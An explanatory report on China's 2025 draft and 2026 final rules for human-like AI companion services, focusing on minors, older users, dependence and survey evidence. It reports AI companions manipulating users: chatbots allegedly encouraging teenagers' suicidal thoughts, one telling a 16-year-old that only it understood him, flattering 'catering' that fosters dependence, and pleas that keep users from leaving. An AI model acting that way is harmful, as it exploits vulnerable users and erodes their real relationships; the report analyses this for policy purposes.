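# Protections for minors and elderly users in China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI

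## What the draft rules are and whom they protect

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a person and interact emotionally with users. The most familiar examples are companion apps, in which the user chats, often over months, with an invented friend or partner that remembers earlier conversations. Most of the draft's 32 articles apply to users of any age, but a few give extra protection to minors and older people. Minors get a special mode, and their guardians get powers of consent and control. Providers must encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and may not offer them services that simulate their relatives.

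The CAC took comments on the draft until 25 January 2026. On 10 April 2026, it and four other departments issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The final rules omit the draft's ban on simulated relatives for older users and add a ban on virtual intimate relationships for minors.

Both texts are titled Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services. "Human-like AI service" is a plainer term for an anthropomorphic interactive service, and a "provider" is any organisation or individual that offers one.

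### The regulator and the legal form

The CAC oversees online content, personal data and algorithms. Companies register certain algorithms with it, and its provincial offices review the companies' safety assessments. It also coordinates the other departments involved in overseeing human-like AI services. Four of them co-signed the final rules: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation.

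China's National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations under those laws, and ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below the regulations. "Measures" is a common title for a departmental rule, and the law professor Zhang Li classified the final text as one in an interview for Legal Daily's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). The word "interim" signals that the issuers may revise the rules as the technology develops, but the rules are binding and the final text has no expiry date. The final text is formally Order No. 21 of the five bodies, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

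China has no general AI statute, so the regulator has to rely on other laws, as the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) observed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*. Article 1 of the draft names eight laws and regulations as its basis, from the Civil Code to the Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace. The CAC has regulated AI this way for some years, one application at a time. The survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, covers this series of rules from those on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and synthetic media (January 2023) to those on human-like services.

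The draft was published for comment and had no legal force. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened the consultation with a notice, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), which gave an email and a postal address for comments. The draft's last article left the day and month of entry into force blank. Public comments can influence the final rules. The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, and the version that took effect that August reflected feedback from different stakeholders, according to PwC (2023). The rules on human-like services also changed between the draft and the final text, including in which services they cover.

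### Which services count

Article 2 of the draft covers services that use AI to simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles, and that interact emotionally with people through text, images, audio, video or other means. The services must also be open to the public in mainland China. *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, an analysis in the Geopolitechs newsletter, explained that this excludes companies' internal tools and products for users abroad. 贾 and 龙 read the article as broad enough to cover foreign companies that serve users in China.

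In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University's AI governance centre, described how developers build such a service. They give a large language model a persona with a set character. The system keeps a memory of its exchanges with the user, and the developers train it further on feedback, to keep the character consistent and carry its emotional tone from one conversation to the next.

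The draft rules clearly cover services such as a virtual girlfriend app or a voice companion that talks with a widower every evening and asks how he is feeling. They do not cover speech-to-text software or image generators, because these do not simulate a person.

Some products fall between these, such as the smart speaker used by Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes how she has spoken to it every day for two years, asking about the weather and what to wear, and thanking it when it answers in its warm synthetic voice. Her questions are practical, but the daily habit and the thanks look more like company. Article 2 of the draft offers no way to decide whether this counts as "emotional interaction", because the CAC did not define the term.

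That gap could have brought in far more than companion apps. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, pointed out that nearly every public chatbot simulates human communication and that most will interact emotionally if a user prompts them to. They found support for this broad reading in the draft's additional duties for "emotional companionship services", another undefined term, since a separate category would have little use if the whole draft covered only companions. Even so, they doubted that the CAC meant to regulate every chatbot this strictly. The draft would have required providers to get each user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations, and Singer and Sheehan expected officials to recognize the burden this would place on Chinese AI companies.

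One alternative was to regulate a kind of behaviour instead of product categories. Singer and Sheehan reported a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Under the proposal, a dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system has emotion recognition switched on, the results affect its replies, and it shows a "structured empathetic style". Conversations with Chen's speaker would probably not count if it did not register her mood, however warm its voice. But the second criterion presupposes the first, so no dialogue could meet two criteria without active emotion recognition. That is difficult to establish for a language model that picks up a user's mood from the words alone and has no separate component for recognising emotion.

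The CAC and its partners narrowed the final rules to "continuous" emotional interaction (some translators write "sustained"). Article 2 gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples, and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* called this a significant shift from broad to targeted regulation. Under the new wording, Chen's weather questions look like ordinary question answering, so her speaker is probably outside the rules unless its maker also offers it as a companion.

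The draft emphasizes continuity because messages that are each lawful can add up to emotional manipulation. A regulator that checks content can block or label a single message, but it can do much less about the cumulative effect. Chen Zihan's Legal Daily article *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) describes how the focus of Chinese AI regulation moved from data and algorithms to content, and then to the relationship between people and machines.

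The exclusions hold only for services "that do not involve continuous emotional interaction", so a homework tutor that remembers a child's worries and consoles her every night could still fall within the rules. The final text sets no number of days or conversations after which interaction becomes continuous. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticised the definitions for this kind of vagueness and proposed a general formula and a list of examples.

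The rules may be hardest to apply to characters inside general-purpose assistants. Doubao and Qwen, two of China's major assistants, had features that let users create their own characters, or "agents". In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University traced the risk to long-term memory and role settings, which can sustain an emotional exchange and make users feel that a real person is answering. According to Sang, the rules cover companions and role-play characters but not task agents, even though the same app may offer both.

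### Minors, guardians and older users

China's Law on the Protection of Minors defines a minor as anyone under 18. The Personal Information Protection Law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires companies to get a guardian's consent before processing it. A guardian is normally a parent, but can be another person legally responsible for the child. The draft's protections for minors all apply to anyone under 18. In the final rules, some apply to anyone under 18, but others, including the requirement of a guardian's consent, apply only to children under 14.

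Neither the draft nor the final rules define "the elderly" by age. China's law on the rights of the elderly starts at 60, so 60 is the natural reading, but Article 1 of the draft does not list that law among the eight texts it names as its basis. It does list the regulation on protecting minors online. The lack of an age threshold is a practical problem for providers, because Article 11 of the draft requires them to collect details of a guardian or emergency contact when an elderly person registers. The final rules require users to give their age when they register, but providers still have no threshold to compare it with.

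董 and 汪 also objected that the final rules identify vulnerable users by age alone, and wanted mental condition taken into account. Their objection is fair, since a recently bereaved man of 35 may lean on a companion app far more heavily than a healthy woman of 62 who uses one to practise English. But a provider can check age once, against a document. To judge mental condition, it has to keep monitoring what the person writes, and people tell these services things they tell nobody else. The CAC did not rely on age alone to protect users, because Article 11 of the draft requires providers to assess all users' emotions and dependence and to step in when they find extreme distress or addiction.

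### The regulator's reasons

Article 1 of the draft sets out general aims, which are to promote the healthy development of human-like AI services and to protect national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations. A CAC official gave much the same aims for the final rules.

An official commentary that accompanied the draft is more informative. It is by Li Qiangzhi, deputy head of the policy and economics institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body. In Geopolitechs' summary, Li began with the technology's promise, saying that companion AI had moved from "mechanical dialogue" to "deep emotional empathy" and that the State Council's "AI+" plan called for developing it faster as a source of emotional support.

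Li then cited incidents abroad. In the United States, families had sued Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, alleging that its chatbots had induced suicidal behaviour in teenagers. Italy's data protection authority had penalised Replika, a companion app, and ordered it to suspend data processing and fix its age checks. Li identified three kinds of risk from such cases. Companies hold users' most intimate thoughts and may misuse or leak them. Very human-like design can foster irrational dependence and withdrawal from other people. Weak age checks and content filters can endanger vulnerable users' mental health and even their physical safety. The stated objectives were to uphold human dignity, guard against addiction and dependence, and protect life.

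Both incidents happened outside China. Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that China had not yet had similarly publicized cases, but that Chinese policy discussions often cited the Character.AI litigation. In the best-known suit, which was settled, a Florida mother alleged that her son had become deeply attached to a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. China's national AI safety framework had already listed addiction to human-like AI products as a risk in September 2025, before the draft rules appeared.

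Li's examples explain the protections for minors much better than those for older people. The Character.AI suits concerned teenagers, and the order against Replika concerned age checks. Neither explains the provisions on emergency contacts for older users or the ban on simulated relatives. The draft also treats older people as a market, not only as users at risk. In Article 6, the CAC encourages providers to develop companionship services for them.

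### The articles that concern minors and older users

Articles 16 and 17 apply to users of every age.

| Article of the draft | Provision |
|---|---|
| 6 | The CAC encourages providers to expand into companionship for older people, once they have shown that their services are safe and reliable. |
| 11 | Providers collect guardians' or emergency contacts' details when minors and older people register, and contact them if a user speaks of suicide or self-harm. |
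| 12 | Providers offer a minor mode, switch suspected minors to it, obtain guardians' consent for emotional companionship services and give guardians controls. |
| 13 | Providers guide older users to name an emergency contact, alert that person to danger, and may not simulate an older user's relatives or people in specified relationships with the user. |
| 14 | Providers need a guardian's separate consent to pass on data from minor mode, and guardians may ask them to delete a minor's chat history. |
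| 15 | Providers audit their handling of minors' personal information every year. |
| 16 | Providers tell users that they are talking to an AI, with pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence. |
| 17 | Providers remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. |

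## What the draft means by addiction and dependence, and what it requires

The draft uses four terms for the conditions that providers must prevent or detect. Articles 9, 11 and 16 contain "addiction" (沉迷), an everyday Chinese word for being too absorbed in something, which also appears in the country's rules on online games. The draft does not use the clinical word, 成瘾. The same three articles contain "dependence" (依赖), which becomes "excessive dependence" (过度依赖) in Article 16, and Article 11 adds "extreme emotions" (极端情绪). The CAC defined none of these terms. Article 30, the draft's only article of definitions, defines only "provider", and the final rules omit that definition.

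Article 11 requires providers to assess a user's "degree" of dependence, and Article 16 requires a reminder only once dependence is excessive, so a user can apparently depend on a companion to some extent without the provider having to react. Article 9, which limits what providers may aim for in their designs, has no such allowance. Article 11 also requires providers to intervene when a user shows "extreme emotions and addiction". Read literally, that would cover only users who show both. Singer and Sheehan translated the phrase with "or", which makes more sense, since a person can be in despair on the first day of using an app, before becoming addicted to it.

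### Four possible meanings

"Addiction" could simply mean long hours of use, which a provider can measure with a timer, without reading the conversation. People's Daily Overseas Edition (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, described a boy who discovered AI chat before he started school and would talk to it late into the night instead of sleeping. But hours are a poor measure of harm, since a student who spends three hours practising spoken English with an AI character may benefit from it.

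Loss of control is closer to what clinicians mean by addiction, in which a person keeps using something despite the harm and finds it hard to stop. An investigation by Zhejiang Daily (2026), *“完美朋友”背后的陷阱与突围*, described a bank executive whose anxiety disorder had been stable for years on medication. He began asking an AI about his condition, grew more anxious the more he asked, woke at night to ask again, and relapsed. He was using the AI to look things up, and nothing in the account suggests he was fond of it. The final rules exclude ordinary question answering, so they would probably not cover his case.

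Other users are emotionally attached and may not want to stop. When China's two largest AI assistants removed their user-made characters in July 2026, some users were angry at losing a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). Companion apps also sell this kind of attachment, so a rule against all of it would amount to a ban on the apps.

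Finally, the AI may displace users' relationships with other people. Zhejiang Daily described a girl in her last year of junior high school who confided in an AI app about schoolwork and her private worries. Within a few months she had withdrawn from other people so much that she struggled to attend school, and her mother took her to a doctor only at that point. The boy in the People's Daily article lost interest in playing outside and talked less with his family. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told the newspaper that young people need real relationships to learn to accept disagreement and refusal. A partner that adapts to all their needs can give them a false idea of what to expect from others.

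These conditions often occur together, but a provider that looks for one can easily miss another. A widower who talks to a voice companion for twenty minutes each evening may be deeply attached to it and still see his friends as often as before. A teenager who uses an app for an hour a day can come to confide only in it. Displacement is the hardest for a provider to detect, because it happens outside the app. Families miss it too. Zhejiang Daily observed that dependence on AI has no obvious setting, unlike dependence on games or short videos, because people use the same tools for homework and office work.

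The CAC clearly had displacement in mind, because Article 9 forbids aiming to replace social contact. Xin Yanyan, the Fudan researcher, sees this as a basic difference from the companion laws of New York and California. She argues that the American laws let users decide the form and depth of an artificial relationship and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while the Chinese draft treats the relationship as part of the user's wider social life.

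A technical standard may supply the missing thresholds. Singer and Sheehan reported in February 2026 that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had already called for submissions on a standard to accompany the rules. The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI also set broad demands, and a TC260 document published some months later explained how to test for compliance.

### What providers may not aim for

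The draft has no separate clause on addiction among minors. The duties in Articles 9, 11 and 16 to 18 protect minors along with everyone else, and the minor mode adds limits on time and spending.

Article 9 forbids providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence. Providers must also be able to protect users' mental health, guide them on emotional boundaries and warn them about the risk of dependence.

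A ban on certain design goals is easy to satisfy on paper. Few companies set out to addict anyone, but they do try to keep users longer and turn more of them into paying customers, which can lead to dependence. One AI product manager told Zhejiang Daily that a core design aim was to make users forget they were talking to a machine. That aim is not obviously one of the forbidden goals, although it works directly against the reminders that Article 16 requires.

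The final rules keep the ban in Article 10, where it applies to "service objectives" instead of design goals. Article 8 adds a ban on conduct, prohibiting excessive catering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and harms their real relationships. A regulator can therefore examine how a companion behaves, whatever its makers say they intended. Another clause bars emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions, as Article 7 of the draft did in similar terms.

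Translators disagree about how the parts of the clause on catering fit together. In City-Yuwa's translation, the clause covers a provider that caters to the user and so induces dependence that damages the user's relationships. Just Security treats damage to relationships as an alternative to dependence. If City-Yuwa is right, a companion that makes a user dependent but leaves the user's relationships intact does not breach the clause. The regulator would have to show damage to relationships, which leaves fewer traces in a provider's data than catering or dependence.

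Catering is singled out for good reason. 董 and 汪 argued that companies deliberately make their systems agreeable, tuning them to each user's views and preferences, because this lengthens visits and brings users back. They cited experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 as evidence that an AI that sides with its users can affect their willingness to repair or maintain relationships. If so, a flattering companion can contribute to displacement even among people who use it little.

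### Assessing emotions while protecting privacy

Article 11 of the draft requires providers to assess users' emotions and dependence "while protecting users' personal privacy", but the CAC did not explain how. A provider can measure hours of use with a timer, but it has to analyse intimate conversations to detect attachment or despair. The resulting assessment is also sensitive, because a provider could use a record that a user is lonely and dependent to estimate how much she would pay to keep her companion, as well as to protect her.

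The draft's consent rule for training data, in Article 15, would probably require a company to ask its users before using their chats to build a detector for dependence, and the most dependent users might be the least willing to agree.

董 and 汪 want providers to consider users' mental condition as well as their age. They proposed a procedure modelled on the suitability checks financial firms carry out before selling risky products. Before a user opened a highly immersive feature, such as a customised romantic partner, the provider would assess the risk using a standard questionnaire and the user's behaviour. It would repeat the assessment if that behaviour changed markedly. The user could contest the result and have a person review it, and the provider could not use it for commercial profiling or pricing. These limits would make misuse less likely, but they would not reduce the monitoring,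 and the questionnaire would add to the sensitive data the provider holds.

In the final rules, the CAC and its partners dropped the explicit duty to assess users' emotions and dependence. Article 13 instead requires providers to identify safety risks that users face and to respond to extreme emotions with calming messages and encouragement to seek help. Providers must still do some assessment, because Article 10 requires them to be able to warn of excessive dependence and Article 18 requires them to issue a reminder when they discover it, but it is now less clear how closely they must look. Just Security pointed out that dependence is not a separate category in the safety assessments that providers submit to regulators, and may appear there only indirectly, such as through figures on time spent using the service. That gives companies a reason to rely on hours of use, the easiest of the four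 conditions to measure.

Hong Yanqing's proposed test for "emotional interaction" also has a problem with emotion recognition, because a conversation must meet two of the three criteria and two of them depend on that function. A provider could switch it off, keep its AI's warm and attentive character, and fall outside the rules, leaving users without the monitoring that Article 11 was supposed to guarantee. A provider that added emotion recognition only to spot users in danger, and adjusted its replies to calm them, would fall under the rules.

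董 and 汪 preferred to judge a service by its relationship with the user. Their indicators are whether the exchange continues over many turns, whether the system adapts to the user's history and preferences, whether its emotional responses go beyond the task at hand, and whether the service exists mainly to build something like a human relationship. A service does not have to meet all four. This test is less exact than Hong's count of two out of three, but a company could not escape it by disabling one component. The regulator would also need to do less technical inspection, since most of these features are visible to anyone who uses the app for a week.

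### Reminders that the partner is an AI

Article 16 of the draft requires providers to notify users prominently that they are interacting with an AI, and to repeat this in pop-ups at first use, at each new login and when users show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Article 18 of the final rules keeps the general notice and the pop-up at signs of dependence but omits the reminders at first use and login, so reminders now depend much more on whether the provider notices the dependence.

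Several lawyers at the firm Han Kun explained the reasoning in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). They wrote that emotional dependence becomes markedly less likely when users clearly know they are talking to a machine. They cited no evidence for this, and there are reasons to doubt it.

The oldest example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s and that many regard as the first chatbot. It matched keywords and answered in the manner of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Liu Shuliang and Chen Xi (2026), in Guangming Daily's *警惕AI陪伴成为情绪刚需*, retold the episode to show how little it takes to move people. Researchers use the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to treat a program as a person even though they know what it is. The story shows that people can become attached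 to a program despite knowing it is one, though a single anecdote cannot show how often reminders fail. Similarly, Yao Rong said that as the conversations go on, a child may stop caring whether the partner is a machine and care more about getting an answer.

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI corrects a false belief, but many attached users already know it is not human. Some may even prefer a machine, and the reminder would only confirm what they like about it. A second-year junior high school student, for example, told People's Daily that he liked talking to AI because he did not have to fear blame.

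Reminders could also hurt the people who most need protection. Just Security cited research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. If a widow has no one else to talk to, a pop-up reminding her that she is talking to an AI may take away some of that relief. Article 16 calls for the pop-up when the provider detects excessive dependence, which may be when she feels most alone. This harm is speculative, and a reminder that also suggested calling a friend or a helpline might do some good, but the draft requires only a statement that the content comes from an AI.

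Cui Jingzi, writing in Legal Daily in November 2026, wanted providers to add to the notice what the service cannot do and what it charges for. If the service offers something like counselling, providers should state plainly that it has no professional qualification. Cui also wanted separate controls to let users turn down the features that strengthen the emotional bond. Even a user who knows that her companion is software could learn something from such a notice and act on it.

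### The prompt after two hours

Article 17 of the draft requires providers to use a pop-up or similar means to remind users to pause after more than two hours of continuous use. The final version, in Article 18, is stricter in one respect and milder in two. Providers need only remind users to pay attention to how long they have been using the service, and they may do so in the conversation itself, which seems to allow the companion to deliver the reminder in character.

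The final rules are stricter than the draft because they require a reminder for every two hours of continuous use, although the translations conflict on this. Geopolitechs' English version requires a reminder when use exceeds two hours, which could mean only one. The Chinese wording, as People's Daily gives it, is 每超过2小时, and 每 means "every". City-Yuwa's Japanese translation agrees with the Chinese. The draft has no 每, so a provider could have read it as requiring one reminder per session.

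Neither version takes account of the total for the day:

| Use in one day | Prompts under the draft, read literally | Prompts under the final rules |
|---|---|---|
| One session of 125 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| One session of 11 hours | 1 | 5 |
| Six sessions of 110 minutes (11 hours in all) | 0 | 0 |

The person with six sessions has spent most of the waking day with the companion and may see no prompt, while someone who talks for 125 minutes once a month gets one. Much depends on what counts as "continuous", and neither text says how long a break must be to restart the clock. If a provider treated breaks of less than fifteen minutes as part of the same session, six sessions with ten-minute breaks would count as one long session and trigger prompts. Tracking total daily or weekly use would also catch this pattern and would add little work, since the provider already has to keep time.

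California's companion chatbot law sets the interval at three hours and, according to Just Security, requires these reminders only for users the operator knows are minors.

Some companies have adopted break prompts voluntarily. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in 2025, and Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence* quoted one that asks, after a long chat, whether this is a good time for a break. This shows that a large provider considers such prompts practical, but not that they reduce dependence. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* reported that OpenAI measures success by return visits and not by session length, so a person who comes back six times a day would count as a success.

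The Chinese rules do not require providers to check whether their prompts change users' behaviour. Yao Rong argued that a platform must do more than install pop-ups and a minor mode to meet its duty. In her view, one must also ask whether the product's design encourages users to keep talking, and whether the platform acts effectively once it finds a risk.

### Leaving the conversation

Article 18 of the draft requires providers to offer an easy way to exit and to end the service promptly when the user presses a button or types a keyword. Providers may not obstruct a user who wants to leave. Of the duties discussed here, this one addresses loss of control most directly, because it protects a decision to stop that the user has already made.

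In the draft, the duty applies only to "emotional companionship services", which the CAC left undefined. Article 19 of the final rules extends it to every human-like AI service and adds voice commands to the ways of leaving. It also forbids providers from continuing the interaction to keep users from leaving. This ban matters because a companion can obstruct a user without hiding any button, for example by answering "goodnight" with a plea to stay or a new secret to share. According to Just Security, laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 address the same tactic by covering messages that simulate abandonment, but only when the user is a minor.

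A single sad reply might not count as continuing the interaction. Cui Jingzi wanted an explicit rule that once a user has asked to stop, the system should respond at once and apply no emotional pressure. The final rules do not mention emotional pressure in connection with leaving. They also protect only users who try to leave, which an attached user may never do.

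## Evidence on dependence among young and older users

Researchers have seldom measured how many users are attached to that degree. Most surveys cover who uses AI and how often, and those that cover feelings rely on one or two questions. Some experiments include full questionnaires on dependence, but the participants in a prominent one were adults with an average age of 40.

### Surveys of Chinese minors

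The figure that Chinese media quote most often comes from a survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center. From June to August 2025, a team led by Sun Hongyan surveyed 8,563 pupils from primary to senior high school, in urban and rural areas of seven provinces and cities. The team used multi-stage random sampling, which usually means drawing schools at random and then pupils within them. This is far better than an open online poll, although the sample doesn't cover the whole country. People's Daily reported in *孩子“只想和AI聊天，不想和真人聊天”，如何引导？* (2026) that 61.7% of the pupils used AI. Use was higher among primary pupils (60.0%) than among junior high school pupils (56.1%).

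According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), more than 20% of the pupils wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. China Central Television's *“AI带娃”靠谱吗?* (2025) had already used the word "only" in December 2025. But Sun Hongyan's own article, *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力* (2026), words the statement more mildly as 想与AI聊天，不想与真人聊天 ("want to chat with AI, don't want to chat with real people"), and 21.5% agreed with it. A pupil who has just quarrelled with a classmate could agree with the milder version and still have plenty of friends.

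Sun words another of the team's figures more strongly than Zou does. Sun reports that 46.4% of pupils say they "only want to ask AI" when something troubles them. Zou (2026), in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds*, reports that these pupils prefer AI to real people when upset.

It is also unclear whether these percentages cover all pupils or only those who use AI. Sun gives them as shares of pupils, but People's Daily gives the 46.4% as a share of pupils who use AI. If both figures are shares of users, they equal about 29% and 13% of all pupils.

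The answers probably reflect attitudes more than habits. Only 35.2% of pupils reported chatting with AI or telling it their private thoughts. That must be a share of AI users, because the same list shows 71.0% using AI for homework, and only 61.7% of all pupils use AI. So some of the pupils who would take their troubles only to an AI apparently don't. The team's closest published figure to a measure of dependence is the 21.0% who felt anxious from using AI too much, which could include anxiety about homework.

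In September 2026, the Communist Youth League and the China Internet Network Information Center published a larger study, based on over 49,000 questionnaires from 652 schools and interviews with more than 5,000 pupils, parents and teachers (李 and 宿, 2026, *青少年发展蓝皮书揭示未成年人用网新特征*). Of the minors who go online, 23.1% were worried about becoming psychologically dependent on AI, though this figure does not show how many were dependent. In the same study, 64.2% admitted to poor self-control with short videos.

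Other Chinese surveys are larger or newer but cover feelings less. The charitable arm of the AI assistant Qwen published a study of 7,316 rural secondary pupils in 15 provinces. About four in ten opened AI every day, according to 秦 (2026), in *首份县域学生AI素养实证发布报告*. The reported results mostly concern knowledge of AI and its use in schoolwork, but they also show that 24% of the pupils had parents who did not live with them, which is relevant to companionship. The China National Academy of Educational Sciences surveyed more than 320,000 pupils in the summer of 2025 and found that 99.7% of those in central and western China had come into contact with AI, far above the 61.7% in Sun's survey that same summer. "Contact" is a looser word than "use", and such a large difference is a reason to distrust comparisons between surveys with different questions.

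### Surveys abroad and reports of harm

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 U.S. teenagers aged 13 to 17, and their parents, in September and October 2025. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reported that 64% of these teenagers had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one daily. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, which covers nearly 2,850 adolescents in three countries, puts daily use at 36% in the United States and 46% in Brazil.

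Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, reported in 2025 that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. That is higher than Pew's figure for all chatbots, so the two organisations must have used different definitions or surveyed different teenagers. Reassuringly, 80% in the Common Sense Media survey said they spent more time with real friends than with AI, according to AI在线's *72% of American teenagers have tried AI companions*.

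Common Sense Media came closer to measuring dependence in 2026 with *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, a survey of children aged 9 to 17. Local News Matters gives the sample as 1,204, of whom about one in four used AI daily. Zimmermann, who directs the organisation's research on young people and AI, wrote in *New youth research identifies signs of AI dependency* that many of those daily users said going without it would be hard. Zimmermann called this one of the first sets of data on signs of AI dependency. There were only about 300 daily users, and a child may find it hard to give up AI because of homework.

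The resulting harm is even harder to count, and most of the evidence is individual stories. Xu Gaoyang, a therapist at Beijing Anding Hospital, told People's Daily that noticeably more of the adolescents who come to the hospital now rely too heavily on AI chat. One patient, a 15-year-old girl, kept mentioning a friend who was very important to her, and her doctor had to ask several times before learning that the friend was an AI. But Xu gave no numbers, and a hospital sees children who are already in difficulty.

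邹 and 刘 (2026), in *为什么一些孩子觉得AI“更懂我”*, interviewed a 16-year-old in Sichuan whom they called Li Yihang. He slept badly and talked to an AI for more than three hours a day, sometimes until three in the morning. One night it told him he didn't need to talk to his classmates and that it alone understood him. The final rules prohibit catering to users in ways that damage their relationships, and these messages look like a clear example. But Li also said he had few friends, rarely spoke at school and had parents who were too busy to listen. The app may have deepened his isolation, but his account does not suggest it was the only cause.

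Researchers have found many similar accounts on Reddit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) sorts discussions relevant to teenagers into 53 topics, including emotional support, attachment, harm and dependence on the platform. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares parents' posts with teenagers' and finds that parents miss some of the risks teenagers raise. It also describes an earlier study of a forum for Character.AI users. They often began by looking for support or playing creatively, then developed an attachment with withdrawal symptoms and relapses, which harmed their sleep, schoolwork and friendships. These are signs of loss of control. However, people who post about struggling with an app are a tiny and unusual share of its users, so the posts show what dependence can look like but not how common it is.

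### Why lonely users do not prove that AI causes loneliness

Pupils with difficult lives are much more likely to prefer AI to people. In Sun's data, the share who did was 25.1 percentage points higher among pupils with very bad relations with their parents than among those with very good ones. Talking to AI may damage family relations, or children may turn to AI because they cannot talk to their parents. A third factor, such as bullying at school, could also make a child both withdrawn at home and keen on a nonjudgmental AI companion.

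Loneliness and AI use can be strongly correlated even if AI has no effect on loneliness. In a hypothetical school where it has none, 200 of 1,000 pupils are lonely. Half of the lonely pupils talk to an AI every evening because they have nobody else to talk to, while only a tenth of the other 800 do so. Of the 180 regular users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 other pupils. A survey of this school would find loneliness more than four times as common among regular users.

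The same problem affects advice to parents. Sun's team found that 36.6% of children whose parents firmly opposed AI wanted to rely on it instead of thinking for themselves, compared with 19.5% of children whose parents supported its use and discussed it with them. Sun concluded that children whose parents forbid AI face a higher risk that is harder to notice. That may be right, but parents may also forbid AI because they have noticed that their child relies on it too much.

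Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence about causes, since a cause has to come before its effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being and that reduced contact with people accounts for the link. A two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which 杨 mentioned, found that AI companions could ease loneliness, but that long-term use was associated with more anxiety and depression. A hidden cause can still mislead researchers. For example, a person whose marriage is slowly failing may talk to an AI companion more each month and also grow more depressed, and the use will seem to predict the depression.

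Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, lonely people and people with failing marriages should be split about evenly between the two groups.

### What the experiments found

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use before and after the four weeks. The dependence scale runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

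The best-known result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this result is a correlation like the others. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonely used the chatbot more. The adjustment does not account for someone whose life got worse in the second week and who then had more reason both to be lonely and to talk to the chatbot.

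Voice and topic were assigned at random, and their effects were small. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among those who talked longest. The comparison is imperfect because the voices themselves led people to talk for longer. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their topics. Among heavier users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. If that result holds up, it casts doubt on an assumption behind the final Chinese rules, which exclude question answering and work assistants on the grounds that the danger lies in emotional services.

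Dependence was rare throughout. After the first week, the average score was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. This is unsurprising because participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent only 28. That is far less than the two hours that trigger a reminder under the Chinese rules, or Li Yihang's three. Most participants had never used a companion app. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that they received $100 for completing the study, so the daily conversation may have been a chore for many of them. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

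Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did contact with other people. Fang and colleagues warned against reading much into this, because every participant used a chatbot, and holidays or the season could explain both changes.

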